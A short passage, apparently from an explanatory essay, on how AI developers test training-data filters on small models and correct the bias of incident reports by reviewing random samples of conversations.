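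Developers should test the new filter on a small model before using it in an expensive training run. A small run can reveal a failure like that of Anthropic's two-step filter, though it can't show whether a much larger model would infer the missing facts.

Incident reports are also a distorted guide to what to remove from the training data, because a harm that affects thousands of articulate users will produce more complaints than one that affects a few isolated people. If the developer removed the subjects with the most reports, it could lose useful knowledge and still miss the rarest and worst harms. Reviewers can reduce this bias by also examining a random sample of conversations, including ones that no filter flagged. They can use the sample to estimate how much the existing layers miss, which is the most important number for the budget calculation.
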